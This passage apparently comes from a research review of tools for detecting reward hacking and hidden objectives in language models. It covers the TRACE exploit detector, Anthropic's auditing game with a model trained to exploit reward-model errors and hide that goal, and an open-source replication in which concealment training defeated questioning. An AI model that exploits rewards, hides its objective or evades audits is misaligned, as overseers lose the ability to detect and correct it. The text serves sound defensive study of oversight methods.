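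TRACE detected exploits much better than having another AI read the reasoning. Wang and colleagues scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most exploits and most of its warnings are correct. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model and leaked math answers, TRACE reached almost 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor. On programming problems, TRACE held at about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

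TRACE can also help find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues trained a model on math data in which about a quarter of the problems contained a leaked answer, then split its responses into two groups by TRACE score. They asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the problem IDs that gave away the answers. It didn't find the loophole when they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

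A low TRACE score doesn't mean an output is good. A policy may need all of its reasoning to compose a persuasive argument for a false answer, so this kind of exploit can look like honest effort. TRACE also doesn't work when a model skips written reasoning, and it is less informative when a model can guess the answer, as on multiple-choice questions. If the starting model already exploits the task, the threshold will be too high. A model may also get a high score without exploiting anything if it keeps writing long after it has solved an easy problem.

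The TRACE score doesn't depend on how an answer looks to a person, so its errors should be largely independent of a human evaluator's. However, it depends on the training reward, which must be available for every shortened attempt. Wang and colleagues expect the score to become unreliable if developers penalize it during training, though they haven't tested this. TRACE is therefore more useful as a warning during a training run than as part of the reward.

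### Auditing training data and internals

An audit checks whether a model has learned an objective that its developers didn't intend. An auditing game tests how well audits work by having one team give a model a known flaw and other teams try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025.

The researchers first wrote documents about 52 fictional errors in reward models. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents and rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. The model began to exploit the other five as well, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to reveal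 this objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the fictional errors and explain why the model had a habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Model, training data and interpretability tools | 1.5 | Yes |
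| 2 | Model, training data and interpretability tools | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model and training data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | No |

All three successful teams found the fictional documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that each respond to certain kinds of text. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviour, and one of the features that became active led the team to the documents. Team 3 noticed mentions of reward models in unusual samples of the model's writing and was about to search the data for them when another search turned up a document by luck. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

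The results suggest that access to training data matters a lot, perhaps more than the interpretability tool. Marks and colleagues found that a simple search for texts with a similar meaning would have led Team 1 to the same documents. But the game may have been unusually easy for teams with data, because the documents stated the errors outright. In ordinary RLHF, a policy learns its evaluators' weaknesses from many separate rewards, and no document lists them. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison of methods, and these teams differed in size and background.

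*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about which methods still work after a model is trained against them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same fictional documents and released the model and its data. Automated questioning often got the model to admit what it was doing before it was trained to conceal its objective, but almost never did afterward. Two less direct ways of questioning also failed, although they had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model.

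One internal feature still became active where the model exploited a supposed error, such as by adding an unnecessary decimal place or recommending a movie, and in the documents that described those errors. The autoencoder had never been trained on this model, so developers may not need a new one for every audit. However, Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. They didn't run a new game with human teams, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have understood the feature. They also didn't train the model against it.

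An audit doesn't depend on whether an output looks right, so its errors are of a different kind from those of human evaluators. But this kind of audit finds objectives that a model represents, and a policy can write a convincing wrong program without representing such an objective. This may be why the probe failed on the programs from the human study. Auditors could still learn from that policy's training that they should try harder tests, because its reward checked only the two simplest tests for each problem.
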